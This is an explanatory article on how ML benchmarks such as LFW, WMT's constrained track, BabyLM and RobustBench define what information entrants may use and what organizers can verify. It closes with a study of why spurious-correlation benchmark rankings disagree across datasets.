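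The category applies to the whole system, even when only one part needs the extra information. A 2009 system combined two sets of classifiers. One set recognized traits such as gender and hair colour, and would have qualified for a label-free protocol on its own. The other compared parts of a face with those of certain reference people, and its developers trained it on several outside photographs of each reference person. The combined system, which was about 85% accurate, therefore belonged under labelled outside data. The same researchers measured human accuracy at 99.2%, which became a popular target. But many of the faces belong to celebrities the judges had seen before, and no LFW protocol allows a method to train on people in the test set.

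### Constrained translation systems

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest with a "constrained" track. The name has stayed the same while the rules have changed a great deal:

| Edition | Tracks | What a constrained entry may use |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Constrained, open, closed | Permitted training data and pretrained models |
| 2025 | Constrained, unconstrained | Any public data, and any public model under 20 billion parameters |
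| 2026 | Constrained, unconstrained | Any data and models that allow the entrant to release the weights, with a final model under 20 billion parameters |

WMT (2025) reduced the three tracks to two and required constrained entrants to release their models. WMT (2026) then stopped restricting the training data. The organizers count every parameter in the final system, including all the models in an ensemble, but they allow larger models in intermediate steps. A small model trained on the translations of a much larger one can therefore still count as constrained.

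The track now compares systems of limited size that other people can reuse. This helps research groups looking for a model to build on, but two constrained entries may have learned from very different data. A smaller contest on compressing translation models, also part of WMT (2026), keeps the older approach. The organizers require all constrained entrants to compress the same model with data from the same pool "to ensure directly comparable results".

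Constrained systems in the main contest compete only with each other, while unconstrained systems compete with everyone. This identifies both the best constrained system and the best system overall. The top constrained system of 2025, Hunyuan, became a recommended starting point for 2026 entrants. If there are too many submissions, the organizers may drop the worst unconstrained systems from human evaluation, but they keep all the constrained ones.

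Neither track prevents a system from exploiting how the contest is scored. Some systems generate several translations and keep the one that a learned quality measure rates highest. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organizers caution that their automatic scores may favour such systems. If the quality measure resembles the contest's own metric, the system is in effect using information about how it will be scored. The official 2025 ranking therefore relied on human judges, and the organizers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026.

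### Word budgets in BabyLM

BabyLM limits the amount of information instead of its source. Entrants train language models on no more text than a person might encounter while growing up, and they may choose the text themselves. The tracks for 2025, as announced on LINGUIST List, and the current ones from BabyLM (2026) are:

| Track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict-Small | 10 million words | 10 million words, with images and teacher feedback allowed |
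| Strict | 100 million words | 100 million words, with images and teacher feedback allowed |
| Multimodal | 100 million words and unlimited visual data | Merged into the strict tracks |
| Interaction | Feedback from larger teacher models | Merged into the strict tracks |
| Multilingual | – | 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese, adjusted for differences between the languages |

BabyLM gave teacher feedback its own track, then merged it with the others a year later. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* reports 2025 results showing that learning from a teacher can produce high-quality models. Entries in the interaction and strict-small tracks beat the organizers' baselines. Since the merger, a model trained only on text can lose to one that also had pictures or a teacher, and the track name doesn't show which information each model used.

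A word budget is easy to state, but two datasets with the same number of words can contain different amounts of information, just as 256 image pairs helped more or less depending on what changed within each pair. In BabyLM this is partly intentional, since choosing good text is one of the skills the contest rewards. In 2025 the organizers added a limit on training compute, which stops entrants from making up for a small word budget with unlimited training.

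RobustBench, a leaderboard for classifiers that must withstand deliberately altered inputs, ranks all entries together instead of in separate tracks and marks those that used extra training data. Readers can find both the best entry overall and the best one without extra data. Like the ticks in papers, though, the marks do not show how much extra data an entry used.

### What organizers can check

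Most of these rules concern training, which takes place on the entrants' own computers. What organizers can verify depends on what they ask for:

| Benchmark | What entrants provide | What organizers can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillionTrees | Predictions and a form | Test scores | Training data, and how entrants used the validation set |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | A paper that declares the protocol | Whether the described method fits the protocol | Whether the description is complete |
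| WMT, constrained track | Weights, a questionnaire about the model, and a paper | Model size and licence | What the model learned from |
| BabyLM | A model, a paper, and a form with hyperparameters | Test scores | How many words the model saw |

Good documentation reduces honest mistakes. According to *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), reviewers may reject a competition paper that does not give enough detail for replication. Huang and Learned-Miller provide a model declaration for authors to adapt. If a paper leaves the protocol unclear, they ask the authors, list the result under the most permissive protocol, or leave it out. The most permissive protocol is a sensible default because authors then gain nothing from a vague description.

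Information used at test time is easier to control. BEHAVIOR, a contest for simulated household robots, has a privileged information track in which the controller can receive the exact position of relevant objects at every moment. Entrants submit the code that requests this information, and the organizers check by hand that it does nothing else, such as teleporting the robot.

The strongest check on what training data an entry used is to rerun its training. The organizers of a music-separation contest, who had found wrongly marked entries on their leaderboard, planned to collect the winners' code and reproduce the results for the tracks with limited data. This is feasible for a few winners with small models, but it would be far too expensive to do for all entries or for a system that learned from a very large language model.

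### Objections to separate tracks

Splitting a benchmark into more tracks leaves fewer entries to compare in each. The full LFW table has seven yes-or-no columns, which allow 128 combinations, of which its curators use six. Huang and Learned-Miller explain that there are too many forms of partial supervision to give each one a category. They also chose not to divide the unsupervised protocol by whether methods used outside images, because it had too few entries. They are willing to add a protocol once enough researchers publish results that need it, which is how the unsupervised one began.

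Having very few categories, on the other hand, groups together methods that use very different information. The non-standard category in MillionTrees could contain one method that merely trains on the validation set and another that uses millions of outside images. A higher score in that category is therefore weak evidence of a better algorithm.

A category's rules can also change while its label stays the same. A reader who compares constrained WMT systems from 2024 and 2026, for example, is comparing systems built under different rules. WILDS avoided this problem by leaving its labelled datasets unchanged and adding a track for the new data. WMT couldn't easily do the same, because a list of permitted data would exclude most of the language models that translation systems now build on.

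Learned-Miller and colleagues give several replies to a more basic objection, that users want the best system and have no reason to care about a handicapped one. Researchers in other fields may not have the millions of images available for faces, so a method that does well with little data is more useful to them. Equal training sets also remove doubt about whether a score comes from a new algorithm or from a huge private dataset.

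Their most interesting reply is that if accuracy with unlimited data were all that mattered, there would be no need for better algorithms. Even the simple k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels an input by looking at the most similar training examples, approaches the lowest error any method could reach, given enough examples and computing time. Algorithms differ in how quickly they improve as data increase, and measuring that requires a fixed amount of data.

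This argument is convincing for people who design algorithms, but it gives someone who only needs to recognize faces no reason to prefer a restricted method. Learned-Miller and colleagues accept that maximizing performance is also worthwhile. LFW therefore keeps a protocol that allows labelled outside data, as WMT does with its unconstrained track.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

Even if every method in a track had the same information, the ranking might not hold on another dataset. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined results published by Yang and colleagues and found that scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a dataset of objects in different contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

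Bell and colleagues also evaluated 22 methods themselves and selected every model by worst-group validation accuracy, so different selection rules can't explain the disagreement. Differences in the labels used for training can't explain all of it either, because Group DRO and ReSample, which samples small groups more often, use the same labels and neither is consistently better. Bell and colleagues also made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

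| Dataset | Group DRO | ReSample |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% |

Some changes of winner between datasets mean very little. LISA came first on Waterbirds, and ReWeight, which gives small groups more weight in the loss, came first on Citybirds. But ReWeight was only 0.3 points behind LISA on Waterbirds.

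To explain the larger disagreements, Bell and colleagues measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model with ERM and another with group reweighting, then compared how well each predicts the labels Y of the worst test group from its inputs X:

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, ERM model) ]

A high K means that countering the spurious correlation helps a lot. K was 2.39 on CelebA and 1.32 on Waterbirds, but −0.47 on NICO++, where reweighting made predictions for the worst group less accurate. NICO++ has little spurious correlation to remove, so a low rank on it is not strong evidence against a method that is good at removing spurious correlations.

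Bell and colleagues consider a benchmark valid if ERM does much worse on some groups than on others, different methods get different scores, and the benchmark agrees most with others that have a similar K. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three conditions, and MultiNLI failed the last. The MultiNLI result is less certain because K depends on the network. Bell and colleagues themselves decline to compare K between image and text models when they recommend methods, and only two of their benchmarks use text.

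They advise a developer to calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on it. In their test on eight datasets, this gave the best result on five, including one tie. But the chosen methods averaged 71.8% over all eight, slightly less than the 72.3% from always using ReSample, the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks. A developer also needs group labels for the new dataset to follow this advice, because calculating K requires them.
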